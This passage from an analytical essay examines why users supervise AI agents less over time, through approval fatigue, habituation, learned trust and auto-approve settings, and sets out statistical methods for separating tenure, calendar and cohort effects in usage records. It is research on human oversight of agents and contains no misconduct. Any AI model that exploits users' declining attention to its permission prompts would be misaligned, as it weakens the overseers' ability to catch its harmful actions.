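The calculation also assumes that she finds out when something goes wrong. A leaked password may do no visible damage for months, and until then she will count the action that leaked it as safe. Once she stops checking, she loses her best chance of discovering such harms. The calculation also assumes that all actions are equally risky. Her experience with test commands is weak evidence about the agent's first attempt to change a live server, or about how it will behave after a model upgrade.

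Even a perfectly calibrated user can check too little if other people bear part of the loss. A developer may sensibly decide that checking isn't worth her own time, while her customers would much prefer that she kept doing it. But a fall in checking isn't always a failure of attention, though discussions of approval fatigue often treat it as one. Whether the fall is a problem depends on what kinds of harm remain and who would catch them.

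### Fatigue and changes of settings

Fatigue builds up during a stretch of work and goes away with rest. It should make a user less careful with everything, including commands she has never seen. Habituation should mainly affect prompts that look familiar. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers fits fatigue, habituation or both, because the planted command was dangerous but presumably appeared in the same kind of prompt as all the others.

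The clinical study does little to settle whether fatigue matters, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload by the number of patients and appointments a clinician had in a year. A doctor with a moderate yearly total can still be exhausted by the end of a given day. To detect fatigue, an analyst would need to know how long ago the user last took a real break. The time since an agent session started is a poor substitute, because a user may open a new session after nine hours of work.

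Unlike the other three processes, a change of settings doesn't depend on a continuing change in the user's mind. She may be as alert as ever, but she has no prompts left to answer, and weekends and holidays don't change that.

A user may also change a setting because she has learned to trust the agent. Aligning users' histories by the date they turned on auto-approve, rather than by tenure, would help to separate growing trust from late discovery of the setting. A user whose trust was growing should have been opening fewer details and answering faster in the weeks before that date, while one who had only just discovered the setting should have behaved steadily until then. Steady behavior is weaker evidence of late discovery if the user was already opening almost no details, since that number could hardly fall.

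### Tests on agent records

The simplest test of recovery is to compare a user's last prompts before a two-week holiday with her first ones afterwards, using colleagues who kept working as a control for anything else that changed on those dates. If habituation explains the curve, she should read more carefully on her return, and her attention should then fade faster than it did when she was new. If learned trust explains it, her behaviour should change little, and if settings explain it, not at all. People also recover from fatigue, but a night or a weekend should be enough, so an analyst can separate it from habituation by comparing the first morning after a holiday with an ordinary Monday morning.

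People also forget what they were working on, which weakens this test. A user back from holiday may open a command's details because she has lost track of the project. Comparing only commands that mean the same thing in any project, such as installing a well-known package, would reduce the problem.

Redesigning the prompt is a better test of habituation, provided the new version gives the same information and looks no more alarming. Users should then pay more attention at first if they had habituated to the old design, and about the same if they had learned to trust the agent. Time to decide is a poor measure, because people take longer to find a button that has moved. How often users open the details or refuse planted commands would be more convincing evidence. The maker should also avoid launching the redesign after a holiday. Vance and colleagues scheduled their design changes around weekends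 so that they could separate the effect of a new look from the effect of time away.

Dishabituation gives another test, but the results are harder to interpret. If a user has habituated, an unusual prompt should make her read the next few ordinary prompts more closely. But an unusual prompt may also suggest that the agent has started doing something risky, which would be a sensible reason to pay attention. An unrelated announcement that briefly interrupts her work would be a cleaner stimulus.

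Comparing familiar and unfamiliar commands may not be enough to detect habituation, because learned trust can also be specific. Someone who has watched the agent run 500 tests has good reason to trust it with tests and less reason to trust it with payments. Habituation should spread to prompts that look alike, even if their risks differ, whereas learned trust should spread to actions with similar risks, regardless of how the prompts look. If a user approves her first payment command without checking it because it appears in the same gray box as the tests, habituation is the better explanation.

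A change of surroundings may have a similar use. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation is sometimes tied to the place or situation in which it developed. If so, a user who moves from a terminal to a web interface might read the same prompts more carefully, even though her trust in the agent should stay mostly the same.

The spacing of prompts can help distinguish habituation from learned trust without a special event. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a paper on why rewards lose their effect within a session, lists the finding that more frequent stimulation causes a faster or deeper decline. Fifty prompts in an hour should therefore reduce attention more than fifty over a week. In the Bayesian example, only the number of safe actions matters, so their spacing should make no difference. The comparison should follow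 the same users through busy and quiet periods, because users who see fifty prompts an hour probably differ in other ways from those who see fifty a week. Fatigue remains a possible explanation unless the analyst also compares how those users treat unfamiliar commands.

Finally, an analyst can look at how long users check more after the agent makes a visible mistake. Habituation predicts more checking because the mistake startles the user, and learned trust predicts it because the mistake is evidence about the agent's reliability. A startled user should relax within a few prompts. But if the user in the invented example is responding to evidence, and had just stopped checking after 268 safe actions, she would need to see about 287 more before she could reasonably stop again.

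### Why a safeguard may change only one process

A safeguard can affect each of these processes separately, sometimes in opposite directions. A sandbox that removes most prompts should slow habituation and reduce fatigue, so that users read the remaining prompts more carefully. But users who know about the sandbox may decide that mistakes will do less harm, and so read those prompts less carefully. If the two effects are about equal, users will on average read the prompts about as carefully as before.

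Other safeguards have narrower effects. A classifier that silently blocks dangerous commands leaves the look and number of the other prompts unchanged, so it should have little direct effect on habituation. It can still increase learned trust over time, because users will see fewer mistakes. A new default changes the settings of people who accept it but doesn't necessarily change how anyone else reads a prompt.

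When a safeguard removes routine prompts, the approval rate can fall even if users pay no more attention to the prompts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The pharmacists may have started to take alerts more seriously. But if the hospital had removed half of all alerts, and pharmacists would have overridden every one of those, the same drop would have occurred without any change in how they treated the rest.

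A safeguard's effect on learned trust should also depend on how much experience the user already has. Suppose a new safeguard blocks 90% of harmful actions before they reach the invented user from earlier, who loses two hours to each mistake. If she believes this, she can reasonably stop checking after 9 safe actions instead of 268. When the safeguard launches, a user like her who has seen 5 safe actions would keep checking for now, one who has seen 100 would stop, and one who has seen 400 would already have stopped. A study would therefore find a great deal of risk compensation among users with 100 safe actions and none among the most experienced users.

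## Why tenure, joining date and calendar date cannot be fully separated

To find such a difference between newer and older users, an analyst has to know how each group's supervision would have changed without the safeguard. One estimate comes from recording how often people reviewed prompts at each level of tenure before the launch and extending that curve. This estimate mixes the effect of experience with the effect of anything the maker changed in those months, because tenure and the calendar date advance together. An analyst with only usage records cannot fully separate how much each contributed to a decline in reviewing.

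### Three dates, two slopes

Let *c* be the month in which a user joined, *a* her tenure in months, and *p* the calendar month. Then

*p* = *c* + *a*.

Suppose that all three have steady effects on the review rate, which here means the share of permission prompts whose details users open. Each extra month of tenure changes the rate by α percentage points, each later calendar month by π, and each later joining month by γ. If μ is the starting level,

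review rate = μ + α*a* + π*p* + γ*c*.

Substituting *c* + *a* for *p* gives

review rate = μ + (α + π)*a* + (π + γ)*c*.

The equation no longer contains the date, and only two slopes remain. The first, α + π, is how fast the rate changes within a cohort as time passes. The second, π + γ, is how much the rate differs between one cohort and the next at equal tenure. An analyst can estimate these two sums, but not α, π or γ separately.

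The table shows an invented example, in which each row follows the people who joined in one month.

| Joined | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| February | | 59% | 54% | 49% |
| March | | | 58% | 53% |
| April | | | | 57% |

Along each row, the review rate falls by 5 points a month, so α + π = −5. In their first month, the four cohorts reviewed 60%, 59%, 58% and 57% of prompts. Each later cohort is 1 point lower at equal tenure, so π + γ = −1. Within each column, on a single date, the review rate is 4 points lower for each extra month of tenure, so α − γ = −4. This third equation adds no information because it is the first minus the second.

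Researchers who study populations have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, which they call the age-period-cohort problem. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) traces the problem to work by Mason and colleagues in 1973, who got around it by assuming that two ages, two periods or two cohorts had identical effects. *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (Gascoigne and Smith, 2021) describes a different approach, which Holford took in 1983. He split each effect into a straight line and the departures from that line, and based his analysis on the departures, which the data do determine.

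Even a sample of ten million users would only make the estimates of −5 and −1 more precise, without providing a way to divide them. Rosenberg and Miranda-Filho (2024), in *Advances in statistical methods for cancer surveillance research*, call π + γ the "net drift" and say that being unable to split it is an intrinsic limitation of observational cohort studies.

### Three explanations that fit equally well

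One set of slopes that fits the invented table is (α, π, γ) = (−4, −1, 0). Here, people review 4 points less with each month of experience. Review falls by another point each calendar month because of something that affects everyone, such as gradual improvement in the agent. Joining date has no effect. A maker that believed this explanation would focus on its experienced users, perhaps by changing how prompts look after the first few months.

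The slopes (0, −5, 4) fit just as well, but with them experience has no effect. Something lowers everybody's review rate by 5 points a month, while each new cohort is inherently 4 points more careful than the one before, which offsets most of the fall among newcomers. The maker should then look for the cause in its own product or in the news about it, because new prompts for experienced users would not address it. If the maker had been steadily strengthening a safeguard since January, risk compensation could explain the whole decline within each cohort.

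With (−5, 0, −1), calendar date has no effect. Experience lowers the review rate by 5 points a month, and each cohort starts with a rate one point lower than the last. Safeguards could not explain the fall within cohorts. The maker would have reason to worry about its experienced users, and about who is joining and what they have heard about the product before they start.

The March cohort in April provides a check that the three explanations fit equally well. Those users have one month of tenure, joined two months after the January cohort, and are observed three months after January. The explanations predict 60 − 4 − 3, 60 − 15 + 8 and 60 − 5 − 2, which all equal 53.

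There are infinitely many other explanations. For any number *k*, the slopes (−4 + *k*, −1 − *k*, *k*) reproduce the table exactly. Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, gives the general rule that an analyst can add any amount to the tenure and cohort slopes and subtract the same amount from the calendar slope without changing the fit. Setting *k* to 10 gives (6, −11, 10), in which experience makes people more careful. So the analyst cannot determine even the direction of the effect of experience without outside information about the calendar or the cohorts.

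This is easy to miss because two natural analyses can give similar estimates of the effect of experience and both be wrong. Suppose a snapshot of all users in April shows reviewing fall by 4 points per month of tenure, and following a cohort over time shows it fall by 5. The snapshot measures α − γ, which equals the tenure effect α only if cohorts don't differ. The follow-up measures α + π, which equals α only if the calendar date has no effect. If the true values of (α, π, γ) are (0, −5, 4), experience has no effect on reviewing, but the two analyses still give −4 and −5.

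The explanations also give identical forecasts for as long as the trends continue. Under all three, the March cohort will review 43% of prompts in June, so a maker that only wants a forecast can ignore the problem. But decisions about oversight nearly always depend on what would happen if something changed, and the explanations differ on that. If the maker could stop everything that changes with the calendar, reviewing within each cohort would keep falling by 4 points a month under (−4, −1, 0) and by 5 under (−5, 0, −1), but it would stop falling under (0, −5, 4).

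Some statistical methods report three separate slopes anyway, by adding an assumption that the analyst may not notice. Matsumoto tested three such methods on 13 artificial datasets with known slopes. Two recovered the true slopes well in only 4 cases, and the third did so in 10. When the methods failed, they estimated a cohort slope close to zero. In the invented example, that bias would favor (−4, −1, 0) whatever the true slopes were.

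### Bends and jumps

The explanations differ from one another only by straight lines. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so adding one to a curve changes how steep the curve is but not how much the steepness changes from one month to the next. If *f*(*a*) is the effect of *a* months of tenure, the change in steepness at *a* is

*f*(*a* + 1) − 2*f*(*a*) + *f*(*a* − 1).

A second difference is the change in a curve's slope from one month to the next, and it is the same in every explanation that fits the data. An analyst can estimate it for the tenure, calendar and cohort curves if cohorts join every month and she follows them for long enough.

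Suppose instead that the invented users' review rate fell by 8 points in the first month after joining, 5 in the second, and 2 in every month after that, in every cohort. The analyst could attribute these changes in pace to tenure, because a cause tied to the calendar would have changed the pace for all cohorts on the same date. The analyst could therefore conclude that the monthly effect of experience weakens by 3 points between the first month and the second, and by another 3 between the second and the third.

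The analyst still can't tell whether the effect of experience levels off. With no calendar effect, experience goes on lowering the rate by 2 points a month indefinitely. With a calendar effect of −2 points a month, experience stops mattering after two months. With a calendar effect of −5 points a month, experience lowers the rate by 3 points in the first month, does nothing in the second, and then raises it by 3 points a month. Okubo makes the same point about surveys, noting that a path with no further bends may have stopped changing or may be changing at a constant rate. This limits how well usage records can test for habituation, which is expected to produce an early drop and then a levelling off. An analyst can see that the early drop is steeper, but has to make an assumption about the calendar effect to conclude that the curve then becomes flat.

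A sudden change at a launch is easier to isolate. If the steady trends in the original table continued, the January to April cohorts would review 40%, 44%, 48% and 52% of prompts in May. Suppose that the maker launches a sandbox for everyone on 1 May, and the cohorts instead review 33%, 37%, 41% and 45%, each 7 points lower. Under every explanation, the extra drop is 7 points, because none of the straight-line trends includes a jump.

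Experience cannot easily account for it either. In May, the four cohorts had between one and four months of tenure. If users suddenly became less careful at four months, the January cohort would have been affected in May but the February cohort only in June. An analyst with a single cohort could not make this check and would have to assume that the tenure curve was smooth at that point.

The calendar curve also has to be smooth apart from the launch. If the maker upgraded the model on the same day, the 7 points include the effects of both the launch and the upgrade. Daily records help because only events within a day or so of the launch can be mistaken for it, rather than anything that happened in May, as with monthly records. The sandbox may also have changed which prompts appear, so the comparison should be limited to kinds of prompt that it doesn't affect.

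A change in slope at the launch is harder to interpret than a jump. Suppose there is no jump, but from May onward reviewing falls by 7 points a month instead of 5. The analyst can measure the extra 2 points but can't be sure what caused them. Gradual risk compensation may be the cause, but the maker might also have begun improving the model faster in May, or employers might have begun pressing their staff to work more quickly. For anyone who joined before May and left the sandbox on, exposure time is the date minus 1 May, so any apparent effect of exposure could instead be an effect of the date. People who joined after the launch have had less exposure on any given date, but they may also differ from earlier users in other ways.

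Averaging over the bend would be a mistake, whatever caused it. According to *Breast and prostate cancer*, a study of deaths in Spain, net drift is of limited interest when a trend has change points. In the invented example, a single slope for the whole year would fall between −5 and −7 and would not describe the months before or after the launch.

The analysis so far assumes that the three effects add up, so that a change on a given date affects newcomers and experienced users equally. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that this assumption is a conceptual error and a more basic problem than the inability to estimate the slopes. No user could gain a month of tenure while her joining date and today's date stayed the same, so it is odd to ask what effect that month would have. This matters in practice for safeguards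 because a user's response may depend on her experience, as it did in the last section's invented example. An analyst who expects this should estimate the jump separately for each cohort. The jump would still be visible in each row of the table, but its size would differ between rows.

### Following the same users

Many of the difficulties in earlier sections come from averaging over changing groups of people, which following the same individuals avoids. The usual method gives each user her own constant in the statistical model, often called a fixed effect, so that the model compares her only with herself at other times. This removes the joining-date effect, γ, because her joining date never changes. It also removes every other stable difference between people, so heavy users would no longer create a false trend by staying longer than others.

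Including a constant for each user does not separate the effect of tenure from that of the date, because a user's tenure and the calendar advance by the same amount between observations. In the invented example, each person's review rate falls by 5 points a month, so the analyst again learns only that α + π = −5. The values of α and π could be −4 and −1, 0 and −5, or −5 and 0.

A common next step is to add a constant for each date, alongside the one for each user, to absorb whatever affects all users at once. But tenure in days is the date minus the user's joining date, so the two sets of constants can together reproduce any straight-line effect of tenure. The model therefore can't separately estimate the linear part of the tenure curve, only how the curve bends.

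Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, prove the equivalent result for event studies, in which economists track an outcome by the time since some event, such as a tax rebate. In their example, one unit experiences the event in period 2 and another in period 4, and both outcomes rise by the same amount every period. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. The event may have had no effect, with both units following the same upward trend from different starting levels. Or there may be no shared trend, and the outcome may depend entirely on time relative to the event, including some anticipation beforehand. They warn that software may handle this ambiguity by dropping a unit or period, effectively at random, and then report a trend that is an artefact of that choice.

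In economics, the problem goes away if some units never experience the event, since their outcomes show the effect of calendar date alone. No such group can exist for tenure, because someone who has never used the agent has no permission prompts to answer.

Okubo shows that the problem is worse when everyone in the data joined on the same date. Tenure then depends on the date alone, so the date constants absorb the entire tenure curve, including its bends. A maker that recruited a thousand people on one day and followed them for a year could learn nothing about the shape of their drift from a model with date constants.

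Okubo's results are encouraging, however, for someone who wants to estimate the effect of a safeguard and doesn't need the tenure curve itself. He proves that the user and date constants remove exactly the part of the curve that cannot be estimated. Suppose that different users receive a sandbox on different dates. If their reviewing would have drifted in a straight line with tenure, the drift does not bias the estimated effect of the sandbox, however steep the line is. Bends in the drift can still cause bias, but the analyst can estimate them and correct for them by adding an indicator for each level of tenure. The correction assumes that the effects add up and that differences in how fast users drift are unrelated to when they receive the sandbox. It may fail for an optional safeguard, because people who drift quickly may also be the first to turn it on.

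The timing of the safeguard can also make its effect impossible to isolate. If it reaches everyone on 1 May, the date constants absorb its effect along with everything else that happened that day. If the maker turns it on for each user on her thirtieth day, having the safeguard is the same as having at least 30 days of tenure, so no regression can separate their effects. Okubo notes that software may still print an estimate, but that its value depends on which tenure indicator the software dropped.

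Suppose each user gets the safeguard on their thirtieth day, and reviewing drops quickly in the first two weeks and slowly afterwards. A plot of reviewing against time since the safeguard arrived will show a bend well before day 30. In most event studies, that bend would suggest that people had anticipated the change or that the groups were never comparable, but here it only reflects the usual effect of early experience.

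### When joining and measurement follow different intervals

So far, cohorts have joined every month and the analyst has measured reviewing every month. If the two intervals differ, she can estimate less.

Suppose a maker admits company accounts only at the start of each quarter but measures review rates monthly, and finds that reviewing rises by 3 points at the start of every quarter. The maker may have sent all its customers a security reminder on those dates, or each user may see a notice every three months after joining. The records would be identical either way, because the January, April and July cohorts would all see their notices at the start of a quarter. If people joined every month, the notices would be spread over the year, and the analyst could distinguish their effect from that of a reminder.

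Okubo gives the general result. When cohorts enter every *d* periods, there are *d* − 1 repeating patterns that the analyst cannot assign to either tenure or the calendar, in addition to the straight line. With quarterly intakes and monthly measurement, *d* is 3, so there are two such patterns. Bends from one month to the next are then no longer estimable. What she can still estimate is bends over three-month steps,

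*f*(*a* + 3) − 2*f*(*a*) + *f*(*a* − 3).

This makes habituation much harder to study, because most of it should happen early. An analyst could still detect the effect of a launch on 1 May, but would have to compare the change from April to May with the change at the same point in other quarters, such as January to February or July to August.

Analysts can also create the problem themselves by grouping users into quarterly cohorts while keeping monthly measurements. Official statistics often mix intervals in this way. For example, Gascoigne and Smith mention British death records that group ages into five-year bands but count deaths weekly. When they fitted a standard model to simulated data with unequal intervals, the estimated calendar curve showed a regular cycle caused by the identification problem. An analyst studying usage records could easily mistake such a cycle for the effect of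 a release schedule.

A maker usually knows the exact day each user joined, so if people join continuously, it can avoid the problem by using the same time unit for joining dates and measurements. The finer unit is better, because merging months into quarters discards information. Where intakes are quarterly, Gascoigne and Smith recommend a method that penalizes wiggly curves, which suppressed the false cycles in their simulations. The method assumes that the true curves are smooth, so the analyst would need to give a jump at a launch its own term. Otherwise, the penalty would spread the jump over the surrounding months.

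Cohorts must also be followed for long enough. Okubo describes a design in which cohorts enter in periods 1, 4 and 8 and observation ends in period 8. This design leaves three separate ambiguities, because the last cohort is observed only once, on entry, and so provides no information about change. The gaps between entries are 3 and 4, which have no common divisor above 1, so two more periods of observation would leave only the straight line ambiguous. These ambiguities depend only on when users join and when the maker measures them, so a maker can work out from a planned schedule what it will be able to estimate before it collects any data. Okubo supplies code for the calculation.

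## Assumptions, bounds and other measures of experience

An analyst can't tell from usage records alone how much of a steady decline comes from experience, however the maker schedules its intakes and measurements. In the last section's invented table, the monthly effects of tenure (α) and the calendar date (π) add up to −5 points, while π and the difference between successive cohorts (γ) add up to −1. To find α, the analyst has to assume something about one of the slopes or measure experience in a unit other than time.

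### Fixing a slope

The simplest assumption is that one of the three slopes is zero. In their review of the available methods, *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) note that most researchers make this assumption by leaving a variable out of the model, sometimes without saying so. In the invented example, α is −4 if we leave out the joining date, −5 if we leave out the calendar date, and 0 if we leave out tenure.

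Leaving a variable out assumes that it has no linear or nonlinear effect, when the analyst only needs to assume that its linear slope is zero. Fosse and Winship point out that she can test the extra assumption of no nonlinear effects. If every cohort's reviewing dropped in the week of an AI model upgrade, a statistical model without the calendar date will fit badly, and she should put the date back. But a good fit doesn't show that the calendar slope is zero, because a perfectly linear calendar effect has no nonlinear part for this test to detect.

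A milder-looking option is to assume that two neighboring groups are equal, for example that a user's first month of experience makes no difference to her reviewing. This fixes the slope just as firmly, and the result can depend heavily on which groups are chosen. Consider the invented variation in which reviewing falls by 8 points in the first month after joining, 5 in the second and 2 in each later month. If the first month of experience makes no difference and the calendar effect is steady, the calendar lowers reviewing by 8 points every month. Experience then raises it by 3 points in the second month and 6 in each month after that, or 27 points in half a year. If the analyst instead assumes that the third month makes no difference, the calendar effect is −2 points a month, and experience lowers reviewing by 9 points over the same half-year. Both assumptions fit the records equally well.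 *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results*, which comments on a study that set its first two time periods equal, says that such a choice needs strong theory or evidence.

A maker may have some evidence of this kind. If it released nothing for two weeks in December, the calendar effect over those weeks was probably small. But if an analyst assumes it was zero, any error accumulates. If reviewing fell by half a point during the freeze for reasons unrelated to experience, she would be wrong by 13 points over a year. With two freezes, she could check that the calendar effect was the same in both, because the records determine the difference between two steps, but she couldn't check that it was zero.

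### Letting a technical rule choose

Other methods use a general rule to choose among the explanations that fit. The intrinsic estimator chooses the one with the smallest effects, as measured by the sum of their squares. Matsumoto tested a form of ridge regression that he treats as equivalent. It applies this rule to the effects of every tenure level, month and cohort, so a slope that runs across *n* groups counts in proportion to

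*n*(*n*² − 1) / 12.

A full table of tenure levels and months always has more cohorts than either, so the rule pushes hardest on the cohort slope.

The result depends on how much data the analyst has. If the invented maker had observed users at four levels of tenure in each of four months (seven cohorts), with the same trends as before, the rule would give (α, π, γ) = (−3.6, −1.4, 0.4), and later cohorts would seem more careful. With the same four levels of tenure and twelve months of the same trends, it would give (−4.3, −0.7, −0.3), and later cohorts would seem less careful, even though users behave identically in both cases. *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models* makes a related criticism of the common requirement that each set of effects sum to zero, because that requirement doesn't carry over to a dataset with different age groups.

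The intrinsic estimator is unbiased, as its supporters say, but only in the sense that its average over many samples equals the value it would give for the whole population. That value need not be the true slope. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) quotes two of the estimator's leading supporters, Yang and Land, as accepting that it isn't meant to recover the coefficients that the data leave undetermined.

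Random-effects models also add a rule, though it is harder to see. They penalize large effects, which helps an analyst with many small groups avoid reading too much into each. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, prove that if only one of the three effects is random, the model sets its slope to exactly zero, because moving that slope into the other two effects reduces the penalty without changing the fit. In the invented example, making the cohort effect random gives (−4, −1, 0), making the calendar effect random gives (−5, 0, −1), and making the tenure effect random gives (0, −5, 4). These are the three rival explanations from the last section, so the seemingly technical choice of which effect to make random determines which explanation the analyst gets.

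When a model has two random effects, its estimates depend on how the true effects curve. Luo and Hodges simulated data in which only cohort mattered and fitted a model with random period and cohort effects. When the cohort effect was a straight line, the model wrongly attributed it to age and period in all 100 datasets. It got all 100 right only when they added a large enough curve to the cohort effect. The choice of random effects also changed the results when they fitted six such models to 54,674 Americans' reports of how happy they were. In the three models with a random cohort effect, happiness rose with age up to 30, stayed level until about 55 and then rose again. In the other three, it rose, levelled off and then fell.

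The most successful method in Matsumoto's simulations was a Bayesian model that penalizes differences between neighboring groups rather than the size of the effects. However, Matsumoto gave bends to every effect with a slope and to no others, so the bends indicated which effects had slopes. They may not do so in real usage records. If habituation bends the tenure curve sharply in the first month while the agent improves at a steady pace, the model will tend to attribute the steady decline to tenure too. No method succeeded when the three slopes cancelled out, because the data were then nearly flat and all three methods pulled the slopes towards zero.

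### Bounds from the signs of effects

An analyst may be fairly confident about a slope's sign even without being able to defend an exact value. Fosse and Winship show how to turn assumptions about signs into ranges of possible values. Suppose that neither experience nor the passage of time makes people review more, so α and π are both zero or negative. They add up to −5, so each must lie between −5 and 0. Suppose also that later cohorts are no more careful than earlier ones, so γ is zero or negative too. Because π + γ = −1, π must then be at least −1. That leaves π between −1 and 0 and α between −5 and −4.

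| Assumption in the invented example | α (tenure) | π (calendar) | γ (cohort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and π not positive | −5 to 0 | −5 to 0 | −1 to 4 |
| The same, and γ not positive | −5 to −4 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 |
| The same, but γ not negative | −4 to 0 | −5 to −1 | 0 to 4 |

The cohort assumption narrows the range for α from five points to one, but it is the hardest assumption to defend. Later cohorts may be less careful because they have heard that the agent is reliable, or because colleagues have told them which settings to change. But early users of a product are often enthusiasts who trust it from the start. If later cohorts are instead more careful, experience could explain between 0 and 4 points of the 5-point monthly decline.

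The other two signs are more plausible but not certain. A widely reported accident might make everyone review more for a few months, and experienced users might learn which prompts deserve a closer look. The records can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. In the invented example, for instance, experience and the calendar can't both be raising the review rate, because their effects add up to −5.

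Assumptions about size work the same way. If the calendar lowers reviewing by 0 to 2 points a month, α lies between −5 and −3. The range for α is as wide as the range the analyst assumed for π, so the method makes her uncertainty explicit but doesn't reduce it.

She can learn more from an assumption about shape, because the records determine the bends. In the variation with monthly falls of 8, 5 and then 2 points, she could assume that experience never makes people review more in any month. Then π can't be below −2, or experience would raise the review rate from the third month onward. If π isn't positive either, experience accounts for 6 to 8 of the 8 points lost in the first month, 3 to 5 of the 5 lost in the second, and 0 to 2 of the 2 lost in each later month. She could then conclude that experience causes a large early drop, as habituation would, but not whether it has any effect after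 that. This is probably the most useful version of the method for studying supervision, because the assumption is fairly weak and the early drop is what matters for the theory. With real data, the ends of each range would also have margins of error.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, used bounds to check a random-effects model of who does not use the internet. They applied the bounds to two national surveys and assumed that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later-born cohorts. The bounds reproduced the main age and period patterns, which Zhang and Ma take as support for those findings.

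This is weaker support than it sounds, because Zhang and Ma had assumed the direction of both trends. If those directions were compatible with the data, the bounds were certain to show exclusion rising with age. The check could still have failed if the directions had contradicted the data, and it does give information about the size of the effects. The comparison is more informative about cohorts. Zhang and Ma had made cohort the only random effect, and in one of the two surveys most cohort differences came out close to zero, as expected from Luo and Hodges' proof. The bounds instead suggested an overall advantage for later cohorts. Zhang and Ma had assumed the direction of that advantage too, but its steepening among people born after 1960 is a bend, so it comes from the data.

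### Cohort effects as interactions

Luo and Hodges also propose avoiding the problem by redefining the cohort effect. In *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, a cohort effect exists only if events on a given date affect people of different ages differently. Applied to an agent's users, the method first fits the effects of tenure and date, then estimates the differences they don't explain. If the February cohort reviews less than expected from its tenure and the dates, the average gap is its cohort effect. The method also shows whether the gap grows or shrinks as the cohort gains experience.

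In the invented table, tenure and calendar date predict every figure exactly. The model's estimates would therefore be zero for every cohort effect, −4 for tenure and −1 for calendar date, the same as if the analyst had left out the joining date.

Luo and Hodges take their definition from the sociologist Norman Ryder, who wrote about birth cohorts. The definition suits those cohorts, which have no history before they begin, but people who join a product already have jobs, habits and expectations. If January's newcomers are mostly programmers and April's are mostly salespeople, the two groups may supervise the agent differently from their first day, even if no event has affected them differently since. When the mix of newcomers changes steadily, the interaction model will attribute the effect of that change to tenure and date. The model is less suited to separating experience from differences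 in who joined than to testing whether a launch affected newcomers and experienced users differently.

### Counting sessions or prompts

All of these methods measure experience as time since joining, but time doesn't change behavior by itself. Behavior presumably depends on how many prompts a user has answered, how many sessions she has run and how many mistakes she has seen. Fosse and Winship discuss methods that use measured causes of this kind to stand in for a time variable. Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017), in *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach*, explain that one such method gives sound estimates if the measured causes account for the variable's whole effect and the analyst has modelled each step correctly.

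If tenure affects reviewing only through the number of prompts a user has answered, an analyst can replace tenure with that number. Because people use the product at different rates, the number can't be calculated from the joining date and today's date, as tenure can, so the three variables are no longer exactly dependent. Suppose two people join on the same day. One answers 100 prompts a month, and their review rate falls by 3 points a month. The other answers 300, and their rate falls by 7. If calendar time affects them equally, the additional 200 prompts explain the additional 4 points. Every 100 prompts therefore lower the review rate by 2 points, and calendar time lowers it by 1 point a month.

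This answer comes entirely from comparing a fast user with a slow one, so anything else that differs between them can distort it. For example, the heavy user's employer may be pressing her harder each month to finish quickly. If that pressure explains the additional 4 points, then prompts have no effect and the calendar lowers reviewing by 3 points a month, but the records would look the same. Giving each user her own constant accounts for heavy users reviewing less from the start, but not for their reviewing falling faster for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

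How closely people supervise an agent may also affect their pace of use. Someone who stops reading prompts gets through more of them, so careless reviewing can cause a high prompt count as well as result from it. The choice of unit also matters, because a user who turns on auto-approve keeps adding sessions but almost stops adding prompts. A safeguard that removes prompts slows the prompt count in the same way.

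A single user's history is even less informative. If she answers prompts at a steady rate, the number she has answered rises in step with the date, and no analysis of her records alone can separate the effects of the two. Only changes in her pace can help, but her busy weeks probably differ from her quiet ones in other ways, such as how tired she is.

### A study of 400 code reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to separate the effect of experience from that of date in how people supervise agents. It studies people on the code-hosting site GitHub who review pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. Reviewing finished code is different from answering a permission prompt, but in both cases a person repeatedly decides whether to accept an agent's work. The sample is 400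 people who had each reviewed at least 10 such pull requests, and who together submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an early and a late part. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early part to 36.8% in the late part. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Dividing experience into ten levels gives a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The smaller rise is safer to rely on because it clearly compares reviewers with themselves. The description of the tenths could mean that Yu and colleagues divided each reviewer's own history, or that they ranked all reviews together by review number, in which case the last tenth would contain only the heaviest reviewers.

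The paper also appears to contain a mistake. It reports that requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% in both comparisons, but averaging the tenths suggests they fell only from about 9% to 7% between the two halves. This doesn't affect the finding on approvals.

Yu and colleagues argue that the rise in approvals reflects habituation more than well-founded trust, mainly because reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. Yu and colleagues reason that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agent would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

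It is hard to see why.

A rational reviewer who trusts the agent more should inspect less, like the user in the earlier invented example who stops checking after enough safe actions. Better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals, because reviewers would find fewer problems. That pattern therefore fits habituation, trust and improvement about equally well. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations either because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, much of that time may be spent waiting in a queue.

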